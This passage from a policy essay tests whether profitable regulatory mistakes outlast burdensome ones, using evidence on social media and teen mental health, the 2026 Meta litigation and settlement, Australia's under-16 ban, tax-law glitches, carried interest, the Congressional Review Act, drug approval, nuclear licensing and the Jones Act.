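Outside researchers can ask a teenager how long she spends on Instagram. Meta, as Facebook's parent company has called itself since 2021, has a record of what it showed her and how long she looked. The difference affects the results. When Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their media use with logs from their devices, the correlation was only about 0.38. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.) If the errors are random, they shrink every correlation that researchers find between use and mental health:

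observed correlation = true correlation × 0.38

A true correlation of 0.16 would then look like 0.06. But the errors may not be random. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than happy ones do, the published figures could be too high.

In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another reported that 13 percent of British and 6 percent of American teenage users who had thought about suicide traced the thought to Instagram.

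Facebook answered that the one-in-three figure referred only to girls who already had body image problems. It added that for eleven other difficulties, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. The company was right that these surveys could not establish cause, because they recorded what teenagers believed was causing their feelings. But the documents showed that Facebook had been studying the danger and had not told the public what it found.

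Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a Meta experiment, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers for the plaintiffs say that Meta buried the result. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That objection has some basis, since a week is short and people who know they have given something up may expect to feel better. Outside scientists could have judged the objection themselves if Meta had published the data.

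### The evidence on young people's mental health

In a US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2011 to about 29 percent in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media are the main cause. Candice Odgers, also a psychologist, reviewed the book for *Nature* and wrote that most of the research does not support him. The timing of the US increase cannot settle whether he is right, because rates rose much less in some countries where teenagers use the same apps.

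The largest studies compare teenagers who use technology a lot with those who use it less. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. They found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, and that eating potatoes was almost as bad a sign. The share explained is the square of the correlation:

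share of variation explained = correlation²

Explaining 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt, Jean Twenge and others objected that this average mixed girls with boys and social media with television. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone at about 0.15 to 0.2, which explains 2 to 4 percent of the variation. Both figures could be right, since they cover different groups and activities. Neither shows whether social media use causes unhappiness, because teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time online.

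Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin got around this problem with Facebook's own history. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages over the next two years or so. A large survey was already asking American students about their mental health, so the three economists could compare colleges:

effect = change at colleges that got Facebook − change at colleges still waiting for it

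Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations where Facebook arrived, by the authors' estimate about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) The method is much better than a simple correlation because anything that affected all students equally cancels out. But Facebook in 2005 had no endless feed or short videos, and its users were adults, so the effect of today's apps on a twelve-year-old girl could be much worse or no worse.

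In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users' well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with similar users who stayed on Facebook. A later, similar experiment, run with Meta's cooperation, covered about 35,000 users before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. These experiments provide good evidence that leaving the platforms caused the improvements, but the participants were also adults.

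Experiments in which individuals quit social media may also measure the wrong thing, because a student who quits alone still has friends who organize their social lives on the app. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off it. If younger teenagers feel the same way, experiments on individuals would miss much of what these teenagers could gain from a rule that covered everyone.

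Reviewers also disagree. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch answered that many of those experiments lasted a week or less, and that the longer ones mostly show a benefit from using social media less. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that nobody could call social media sufficiently safe for children. Later that year a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restrictions on access.

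The better studies find small effects, but a small average effect can still affect many people. Suppose 15 percent of 25 million teenagers are above some threshold for depression, and scores follow a bell curve. If everyone's score worsens by 0.085 standard deviations, the share rises to about 17 percent, or roughly half a million more teenagers. If the shift is 0.04, about a quarter of a million more cross the threshold. The evidence on teenagers does not yet rule out no shift at all.

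### When slow regulation is no mistake

Failing to restrict social media is a policy mistake only if restricting it would have been better, so showing that social media does some harm is not enough. If the harm is close to zero, a government that did nothing for ten years made no mistake, and a ban would have been a false positive. Bans and age checks also have drawbacks. Adults may have to show identification to read lawful material, and a ban could cut some isolated teenagers, including gay teenagers in hostile families, off from online friends of a kind they can't find at home.

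The answer therefore depends on the remedy. Turning off a child's notifications at midnight does her almost no harm and might help her sleep, so it is probably worth doing even if the effect on depression is tiny. Excluding every child under 16 from social media needs much stronger evidence. Governments were probably too slow to adopt the low-risk measures, but it is much less clear that they were too slow with the drastic ones.

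Social media companies contributed to the uncertainty because they held the best data and had no interest in sharing it. A government that waits because the evidence is weak may still be acting sensibly on what it knows.

### Congress, the states and free speech

The Kids Online Safety Act, first introduced in 2022, would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote before the session ended. Meta opposed it, while Microsoft, Snap and X supported it. Civil liberties groups also objected, fearing that officials would use the law against material about sexuality. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and that December a House subcommittee advanced a weaker version that would also have overridden many state laws.

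States acted sooner and then had to defend their laws in court. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued over most of them. A federal judge blocked California's 2022 law on the design of services for children before it took effect, and another struck down Arkansas's age-check law in March 2025. Later rulings were more favourable to the states. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional. Appeals courts then let a Florida law on children's accounts and most of a California law on personalised feeds take effect.

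The right to free speech protects teenagers who want to read as well as companies that want to publish, but it also makes scientific doubt unusually useful to the companies. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies cited to support it showed correlation, not causation. A state that restricts social media may face the same objection, and the companies hold much of the evidence that could answer it.

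### The trials of 2026

Lawyers found a way round Section 230 by suing over how companies designed their apps. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed such a claim over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In October 2023, 33 state attorneys general sued Meta over features including "likes", beauty filters and infinite scroll (Fortune, 2023). Plaintiffs whose cases survived gained access to internal documents, which juries first saw in 2026.

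The first Los Angeles trial concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes a Meta document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never listed social media as a factor. The jury had to decide only whether her use of the platforms was a "substantial factor" in her troubles, and on 25 March it found that it was. Meta owed 70 percent of the $6 million award. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

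One woman's case cannot settle how social media affects teenagers in general, and $6 million is very little for companies of this size. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled the public about how well it protected children from predators. Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that a judge added $567 million in August, mostly for treatment services for young people. Claims about deception avoid much of the scientific dispute, because a state can prove that a company lied about a risk without proving how much depression the risk caused.

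The states' own trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. According to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*, the judge called the states' proposed penalty of $1.4 trillion unreasonable and Meta's proposed $4 million "not even a slap on the hand". Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states and territories for up to $17.1 billion. The judge approved the deal with 29 of the states the same day (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

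The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes. Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide their "like" counts, silence notifications at night and during school, and offer a feed that does not use their personal data. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours.

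Bansal and Hendrix (2026) point out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the deal does not address infinite scroll, which the states had complained about in 2023. An independent auditor will check compliance, but the states must apparently keep the reports confidential. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It owes about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on comparable obligations. That condition partly protects Meta from losing teenagers to less restricted apps and gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

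The payments run over ten years, so even the maximum comes to about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue. The two-hour limit may also do less than it appears to. American teenagers told Gallup in 2023 that they averaged a little under an hour a day on Instagram, so the limit restricts only heavy users, though they may well be the teenagers who most need it.

According to CyberInsider, the settlement also creates a research foundation, and Meta will give it data from users who agree to share it. This is better than what outside scientists had before, although users who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't.

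Other disputes have ended before the evidence was presented in public. Snap, the last defendant in a second Los Angeles trial, settled in November, two days before opening statements. Kitson (2026), in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, notes that settling early spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view. Plaintiffs have good reasons to accept, since they get money sooner and avoid the risk of losing, but the public learns less about the product.

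### Australia's minimum age

Australia's Parliament took the drastic step of setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025. It penalises platforms that do not take reasonable steps to keep younger children off, but not the children or their parents.

The first results were weak. The national regulator, eSafety, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent to 42.1 percent in three months. But many children can watch without an account, and the share who used the platforms at all fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, according to the CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. Half of those who still had accounts said nobody had asked their age. A separate study of 408 adolescents, described in Xinhua's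 *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), found that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still on restricted platforms. Some used fake accounts, and others used a friend's or relative's.

FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) reported that the regulator blamed the platforms for ineffective age checks. The regulator had already announced investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March (Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026)). The law leaves the checks to companies that earn money from the users they are supposed to exclude, so weak checks are not surprising. But determined teenagers would get past good checks too, and the figures do not show how much of the failure is the companies' fault.

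Australia arranged follow-up research, which the United States failed to do with leaded gasoline in 1926. The regulator is tracking more than 4,000 children and their families for two years. eSafety's *Early days* (2026) presents the first figures as a snapshot, not as a finding on whether any platform broke the law. If children's mental health does not improve even after the checks get better, that will be evidence against the ban.

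Other countries are advancing similar laws without waiting for the answer. Xinhua lists Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among them. Britain already had an Online Safety Act, which the government first proposed in 2019. The act's main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025.

### Does the recent speed weaken the thesis?

Meta agreed to substantial changes just under five years after Haugen's documents appeared, and less than three years after the states sued. The tobacco companies settled with the states 48 years after the main studies of smoking and lung cancer. Meta agreed sooner even though it is one of the most valuable companies in the world and the scientific case against it is much weaker than the case against cigarettes was. This counts against the view that business power reliably blocks costly corrections for decades.

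The response was fast partly because its supporters had solved the organising problem Olson described. Lawyers who take a share of any damages have a reason to represent thousands of families who would never have formed a lobby, and these lawyers could copy the tobacco cases. Parents are numerous, politicians of both parties wanted their approval, and no committee chairman could stop dozens of states from suing.

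The asymmetry is easier to see within Congress. A House vote of 420 to 4 in 1995 led to immunity for online services within six months, whereas a Senate vote of 91 to 3 in 2024 for a bill to protect children did not produce a law before that Congress ended. The comparison is suggestive but unfair, because the asymmetry thesis concerns mistakes for which the evidence is about equally clear. The flaw in the Prodigy ruling was obvious from reading it, while the benefits of the children's bill were uncertain and serious people thought it would suppress lawful speech.

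The recent speed of correction weakens the thesis somewhat, though less than the dates suggest. Correction time is counted only until a fix takes effect, and a rule can take effect but change very little. Australia passed its law in about a week, but three months after it took effect, more than four in five of the children it covered were still using the platforms.

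## Rules that burden firms, repealed quickly or kept for decades

Lead, tobacco and social media mostly show how long profitable mistakes can last. They provide less evidence about the other half of the asymmetry thesis, that mistakes which cost firms money get fixed quickly. Ethyl got its higher lead limit within ten months, and Congress twice took thirteen months to remove an agency's power over cigarettes, but none of these decisions corrected a mistake. The Prodigy ruling is the only clear example so far of a mistake that burdened firms. American tax law provides two more, which hardly anyone defended.

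### Two drafting errors in the 2017 tax law

President Trump signed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act on 22 December 2017, after Republicans rushed it through Congress with no Democratic votes. It gave farmers and other owners of unincorporated businesses a new 20 percent deduction. According to the accounting firm EY (2018), farmers could apply the deduction to their gross income from sales to cooperatives, but only to their net income from other sales.

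Suppose a farmer sells $500,000 of grain that cost $400,000 to grow. If she sells to a private buyer, she deducts 20 percent of her $100,000 profit and pays tax on the other $80,000. If she sells to a cooperative, she deducts 20 percent of the full $500,000, or $100,000, and owes no tax on her profit. Private buyers could hardly compete, and KDHL, a Minnesota radio station, reported that some were looking into becoming cooperatives.

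This error was called the "grain glitch". Storch (2018) notes in *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2018 (P.L. 115-141) Removes Unintended Incentive* that lawmakers said they had never meant to favour cooperatives. The fix was left out of a February spending bill but became law in another on 23 March 2018, 91 days after the error. According to Tidgren's *"Fix" to Grain Glitch is Now Law*, it took up 17 pages at the end of a 2,232-page bill and was retroactive to 1 January.

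That is very fast for Congress, but the repair was not simply a favour to business. Cooperatives are politically organised too, and they gave up a windfall while keeping a deduction much like one they had before 2018. The grain traders' association, NGFA (2018), praised the repair as "stakeholder-driven", which is fair, since it was a settlement between two groups of firms. Democrats also had to agree, and Feed & Grain reported that they were not eager to help Republicans fix the law. In return, they got more tax credits for low-income housing.

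The "retail glitch" lasted much longer. Congress had meant to let shops, restaurants and other businesses deduct the full cost of renovating their interiors immediately. But the drafters forgot to add these renovations to the list of property that businesses write off over 15 years, which they had to be on to qualify for the immediate deduction. Businesses therefore had to spread the deductions over the default period of 39 years. A restaurant that spent $390,000 could deduct only about $10,000 in the first year. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, this reduced its tax that year by $2,100 instead of $81,900. The restaurant would eventually deduct the full amount, but at 5 percent interest the delayed deductions were worth less than half as much as an immediate one.

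Tax advisers spotted the problem immediately, according to JD Supra. The accounting firm Wipfli's *The "retail glitch" is finally fixed* explains that the tax agency could not fix it alone. Businesses therefore had to wait for Congress. Bloomberg Tax's *Correcting the Retail Glitch* traces the fix to the pandemic relief law of 27 March 2020. That was 826 days after the error, about nine times as long as the grain fix took.

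The asymmetry thesis does not easily explain this case, because the victims were organised and no rival firm profited from the error. But Democrats, who controlled the House from January 2019, saw little reason to improve a law they had opposed unless they got something in return. The grain error was also more urgent, because farmers were already choosing where to sell. Congress made both repairs retroactive, so the firms got their money back. No later repair can undo the harm to a child who has breathed lead, and this difference has nothing to do with political influence.

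### Carried interest

By comparison, the tax treatment of carried interest benefits firms, and politicians of both parties have called it a mistake. Carried interest is the share of a fund's profits that private equity and hedge fund managers receive, usually 15 to 25 percent, according to Marples (2010), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service. Managers mostly pay the capital gains rate on it, which is at most 20 percent. Critics regard it as pay for the managers' work, which would be taxed at up to 37 percent. At the top rates, the difference on $10 million a year is $1.7 million.

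Congress held hearings on the carried interest tax break in 2007. The House passed a partial change in 2010, and a senator tried again that September, but the effort failed (Primack, 2010, *Is the umpteenth time a charm?*). The 2017 tax law only made managers hold their investments for three years instead of one to get the lower rate, which Fortune (2024) called a small concession. In early 2025 President Trump asked Republicans to end the tax break. NOTUS's *Trump Wanted to Close This Wall Street Tax Loophole* reports that House Republicans left it alone after expensive lobbying by private equity and venture capital firms. It was still in place in September 2026, when Senator Elizabeth Warren revived a bill that would end it (Almazora, 2026, *Private equity faces challenge from Warren's revived Stop Wall Street Looting Act*).

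The most revealing attempt to change the taxation of carried interest came in 2022, when Democrats needed every one of their senators. Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona saved the provision, according to Axios' *The unkillable carried interest tax loophole* (2025). Democrats replaced the proposed change with a 1 percent tax on companies that buy back their own shares. The change would have raised about $14 billion over ten years, while the new tax was expected to raise about $74 billion, mostly from large companies across industries. This outcome fits Olson better than Lindblom, because Olson thought particular industries were strong and business as a whole was weak.

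Still, carried interest is a poor match for the two glitches, because it is not a drafting error and some economists defend it. *Carried Interest Tax Hike Would Barely Dent Federal Debt, Analysis Finds* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a Tax Foundation estimate that a higher rate would have a high cost and a low benefit. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Treatment of Carried Interest* cites an official estimate that taxing it as ordinary income would raise $13 billion over ten years, a small sum in the federal budget. A delay in changing a rule is easier to excuse when any harm is small and its existence is disputed.

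A closer match comes from the 2017 law itself. Its new three-year rule exempted carried interest held by "a corporation", and some fund managers hoped to use a type of small corporation whose profits pass straight to the owner's personal tax return. On 1 March 2018, after 69 days, the Treasury announced that it would issue regulations to close the gap. This was the quickest response of the three, although the error favoured the fund managers. The Treasury thought it could fix this one itself, whereas the other two needed Congress. For drafting errors, at least, the speed of correction seems to depend more on the number of veto points than on whose money is at stake.

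### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 also gives Congress a fast way to repeal recent agency rules. The Senate can pass a repeal by a simple majority after at most ten hours of debate, while most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The president must still sign the repeal, and the agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law allows it. When the presidency changes hands, the new Congress gets another chance to repeal rules from roughly the last 60 working days of the previous Congress.

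The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) counts 43 repeals up to October 2026. The last column below sorts them by subject, which takes some judgement.

| Years | Party in control | Rules repealed | Effect on firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Republican | 1 | Removed a burden |
| 2017–18 | Republican | 16 | About 10 removed a burden, 6 mainly concerned other matters |
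| 2021–22 | Democratic | 3 | All 3 ended relief that firms had just received |
| 2025–26 | Republican | 23 | About 22 removed a burden |

About 33 of the 43 repeals therefore helped firms and three hurt them. The six others in 2017 dealt with subjects such as schools, family planning and gun purchases. The first use of the Act shows how much faster a rule can be repealed than made. The Labor Department spent about ten years on a rule to prevent workplace injuries from lifting and repetitive motion, and issued it in November 2000. Congress and President George W. Bush repealed it four months later, and the department has not replaced it.

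The Act is formally neutral, and Democrats used it in 2021 to restore limits on methane from oil and gas wells. But because it can only repeal rules, it cannot help when the mistake is the lack of one, as with lead before 1973. It is therefore more useful to firms that want relief from rules than to people who want protection.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act only once in its first 20 years, but recent Congresses have applied it more broadly. In April 2026, Congress repealed a ban on mining in part of a Minnesota forest more than three years after officials imposed it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the Act's 60-day clock starts when Congress receives a rule, and agencies never sent over many decisions that they did not regard as rules. If Congress's auditors later decide that an old decision was a rule,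 the clock starts then. In 2025, Republicans also repealed three permissions for California to set stricter vehicle standards, although the auditors and the Senate's adviser on procedure had said that the Act did not cover them.

The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) found that 18 of Congress's 22 repeals that year concerned the environment. Five of them struck rules that advocacy groups had obtained by suing for a deadline, the same tactic that forced the EPA to limit lead in 1973. Because these repeals also ban similar rules, they may leave the groups worse off than before they sued.

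This record is weaker evidence of business power than it looks. Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and early 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*, and Congress has repealed about one in 2,500. The American Action Forum's *Congressional Review Act* (2025) put the total cost of the 14 rules repealed in early 2017 at $3.7 billion, which is small relative to the American economy. The Biden administration finished its most important rules early enough to protect them from this kind of repeal. Party control also matters a great deal, since business had organised lobbies in 2021 too and lost all three votes. Nobody has shown that most of the repealed rules were mistakes. The record shows that firms can get relief quickly when their allies control both Congress and the presidency, which is a weaker claim than the asymmetry thesis.

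When the fast route does not apply, firms can wait decades. Developers had long complained about slow federal permits before the Senate passed a broad reform by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026. Conservationists fear that it will open public lands to unchecked building (Peterson, *Senate Passes BAAJA, the Massive Permitting Bill That Will Expedite Development*, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 3 December (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

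### Easterbrook's argument for the opposite asymmetry

In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that antitrust mistakes that burden firms are likely to outlast mistakes that profit them. Judges will sometimes permit a business practice that harms competition and sometimes ban a useful one. If they permit a harmful practice, the firm can charge too much, but its high prices attract rivals who eventually take its customers. A mistaken ban is harder to correct because other courts follow the precedent and no firm may use the practice to show that the judges were wrong. "A practice once condemned is likely to stay condemned," he wrote. He concluded that judges should prefer to err by permitting too much.

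His argument depends on how fast competition works. Suppose each error costs consumers $10 million in its first year. A wrongful ban goes on costing $10 million a year, so after thirty years it has cost $300 million. The cost of a wrongful permission shrinks as rivals arrive:

total cost after n years = first year's cost × (1 − sⁿ) ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is the share of the cost that remains from one year to the next.

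If competition removes 20 percent of the remaining harm each year, s is 0.8 and the wrongful permission costs about $50 million over the same thirty years, so Easterbrook is clearly right. If competition removes only 2 percent a year, the permission costs about $227 million, which is still less than the ban. But if the permission did twice as much harm as the ban in the first year, it would cost about $100 million with fast competition and about $455 million with slow competition, more than the ban in the slow case.

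Antitrust history gives some support to the view that precedent can preserve a wrongful prohibition. In 1968 the Supreme Court forbade manufacturers to set a maximum price for the shops that sold their goods, although such limits usually help shoppers. The Court took until 1997 to overrule that decision, and then did so unanimously. But precedent can preserve a wrongful permission just as well. The Court exempted baseball from antitrust law in 1922, called the exemption an "aberration" in 1972 and kept it anyway. In 1998 Congress removed the exemption, but only for the employment of major league players.

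Competition corrects high prices because customers who overpay can go elsewhere, but it does not correct pollution in the same way. A driver who bought unleaded gasoline in 1950 would have paid more, mostly for the benefit of other people's children. Refiners who left out the lead would have lost customers, so competition would have prolonged the mistake. Easterbrook's prediction may hold for many business practices that antitrust courts judge, but it does not hold for product hazards whose victims are not the buyers.

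Wrongful bans also often have the support of businesses that profit from them. The 1968 ban burdened manufacturers but protected dealers who wanted to charge more. Easterbrook knew that firms use antitrust law against their rivals, and he advised courts to be suspicious when a competitor sues.

### Drug approval

Drug regulation is a stronger counterexample, because the industry it burdens is rich and well organised. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. His estimate may be too high, since the number of new drugs was also falling in other countries. But some useful drugs reached patients in Europe years before they reached patients in the United States.

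The FDA's incentives pushed it towards delay. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year and kill 100. If the agency approves it, the 100 can be identified, and their families can testify before Congress. If the agency waits, 900 more people die on balance, but hardly any of their families will know that the drug could have helped. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. The "fire alarms" that Congress relies on can thus be biased against firms too.

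Drug companies waited thirty years for a substantial remedy for slow approvals. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge them fees and hire more reviewers, and typical approval times fell from roughly two years to about one by the end of the decade. AIDS patients, who had demonstrated outside the agency in 1988, probably did as much as the industry to make delay look dangerous.

The slow approval system benefited established drug manufacturers to some extent. Expensive trials keep small competitors out, and until 1984 makers of generic copies often had to repeat trials that the original manufacturer had already run. But every month of delay also cost the established manufacturers sales under patent. In 1984 Congress gave them back up to five years of patent life for the time lost, in a deal that also let generic makers skip the repeated trials. The counterexample still holds, because the large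 companies would have preferred faster approval and did not get it for a long time.

Before a drug is approved, the default is to keep it off the market. Once it is on sale, the default is to leave it there, and the likely error changes from delaying a useful drug to keeping a useless one. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence and on condition that the company run a larger trial. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. This delay and the FDA's slowness to approve useful drugs are both consistent with inertia, since in each case the agency kept to the default.

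### Nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not approve construction of any new reactor between 1978 and 2012. Later applicants faced large costs before they could build anything. NuScale, which designs small reactors, reported spending about $500 million to prepare its design for approval and get it through review. Coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution, so excessive delay in licensing reactors could easily cause more deaths than it prevents.

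Licensing was only part of the reason for the gap. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and high interest rates made long projects expensive. For much of the period, few companies applied for a permit, so it is hard to say how long the mistake lasted, but reactor companies complained about the process for decades. Congress gave them some relief by passing laws to streamline it in 1992, 2019 and 2024, although NuScale incurred its costs long after the first of these.

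Coal and gas companies profit when nobody builds reactors, but the thesis also needs evidence that they did much to keep the licensing rules in place. The better-documented defenders of those rules are environmental groups, worried neighbours and officials who feared another accident. The privileged position that Lindblom attributes to business should have helped the builders of reactors, who promised investment and jobs, but it evidently did not help them enough.

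### Shipping and other rules that protect incumbents

The Jones Act of 1920, by contrast, is still in force after 106 years. It requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed. A tanker from an American shipyard costs about four times as much as one from Asia. Refiners, farmers and retailers in Hawaii and Puerto Rico pay for this, and many of them have campaigned against the law.

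Its obvious beneficiaries are the shipyards and domestic shipping lines, which would lose much of their business if foreign-built vessels could compete. The seafarers' unions support them. Defenders also argue that the navy needs American shipyards and crews in wartime. This is a serious argument, but subsidising the yards directly would probably achieve the same thing at lower cost.

Many rules burden some firms and help others profit. In the 1960s, American states began requiring hospitals to obtain a "certificate of need" before expanding, which officials hoped would restrain spending, and in 1974 Congress pressed all states to do so. Congress dropped the policy in the 1980s after it failed to restrain spending, but most states still have such laws. Existing hospitals profit from these laws by using them to object to new competitors.

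Established firms cannot always preserve the rules they favor. The federal government set airline fares and routes from 1938 until Congress ended the system in 1978, even though most large airlines wanted to keep it. Economists had shown that fares were much lower on flights within California and Texas, where the federal rules did not apply. This gave reformers a working example to point to, which Patterson and other critics of leaded gasoline lacked.

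### Restating the thesis as net interest

The Jones Act is a burdensome mistake and a profitable one at once, since repealing it would raise some firms' profits and lower others'. An obvious way to handle such cases is to add up both sides:

net interest in repair = gains to organised firms − losses to organised firms

The restated thesis is that mistakes last longer the further this figure falls below zero. This removes some apparent counterexamples, but not yet the Jones Act. Protection usually costs buyers more than it earns the protected firms, so the figure for repealing the Act may well be positive.

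Explaining why the law survives requires Olson's point about size. Suppose ten shipping firms together gain $1 billion a year from the law and 100,000 other firms together lose $2 billion. Each shipping firm has $100 million a year at stake and will lobby hard. Each of the others loses $20,000, which would not pay a lobbyist for long. The restated thesis therefore has to give more weight to interests concentrated in a few firms.

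| Mistake or alleged mistake | Original thesis predicts | Net interest, weighted for concentration, predicts | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain glitch | Unclear, firms on both sides | Unclear | 3 months |
| Retail glitch | Fast | Fast | 2 years 3 months |
| Carried interest | Slow | Slow | 19 years since the 2007 hearings, unrepaired |
| Slow drug approval | Fast | Fast | 30 years |
| Slow nuclear licensing | Fast | Depends on how much weight coal and gas companies get | Decades, with partial repairs from 1992 |
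| Jones Act | Unclear, firms on both sides | Slow | 106 years, unrepaired |

The restated theory now correctly predicts what happened with the Jones Act, but it still fails on drug approval. That failure counts in the theory's favor, because a theory that could explain every row of the table would probably rule nothing out.

The thesis becomes unfalsifiable if someone decides which interests to count, and how heavily, after seeing how long the rule lasted. Almost every rule is profitable for somebody, even if only the laboratories that run the required tests. A defender of the thesis can explain the long life of nuclear licensing by pointing to coal companies, but could have pointed to the companies that build reactors if Congress had simplified licensing in 1985.

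Researchers can avoid this by setting the weights from records of the interests involved before looking up how long each mistake lasted. The results could then show that the thesis is wrong. American lobbyists have had to report their clients and spending since the 1990s, and companies file comments on proposed rules. Share prices also help, since a firm's shares should rise on the day a repair becomes more likely if investors expect the firm to gain from it. The thesis fits the cases here better when one concentrated industry defends a rule or a tax break than when an industry is trying to escape a burden.

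## Studies that compare many policies

Leaded gasoline, cigarettes and the Jones Act are well-known policy failures partly because they lasted so long. Few historians write about mistakes that officials fixed within a year, so people who learn about policy from case histories will think mistakes last longer than they do.

The exaggeration can be large. Suppose nine mistakes last two years each and a tenth lasts forty, so that the average is 5.8 years. If the chance that a historian picks a mistake is proportional to how long it lasted, then:

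average duration in the histories = sum of squared durations ÷ sum of durations

For these ten mistakes, the average in the histories would be 28 years. This would create an asymmetry only if historians picked different kinds of mistake in different ways. They might, because a poison that harmed children is a better subject for a book than a form that wasted companies' time. If historians chose profitable mistakes for their notoriety and burdensome ones at random, the profitable ones would seem to last almost five times as long, even if the two kinds were identical.

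The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects case histories of hazards, each written by an expert whom the agency asked to date the early warnings. A weakness of the collection is that every case turned out to be a false negative, a real hazard that governments had left uncontrolled. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the sequel, Hansen and Tickner report that the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

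### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched for phrases like "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. Most came from a handful of books, several by writers who thought the public worried too much about chemicals.

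They counted a case as a false positive if it met two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given scientists "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose it. Only four cases passed. The full list divides like this:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
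| Nobody regulated | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

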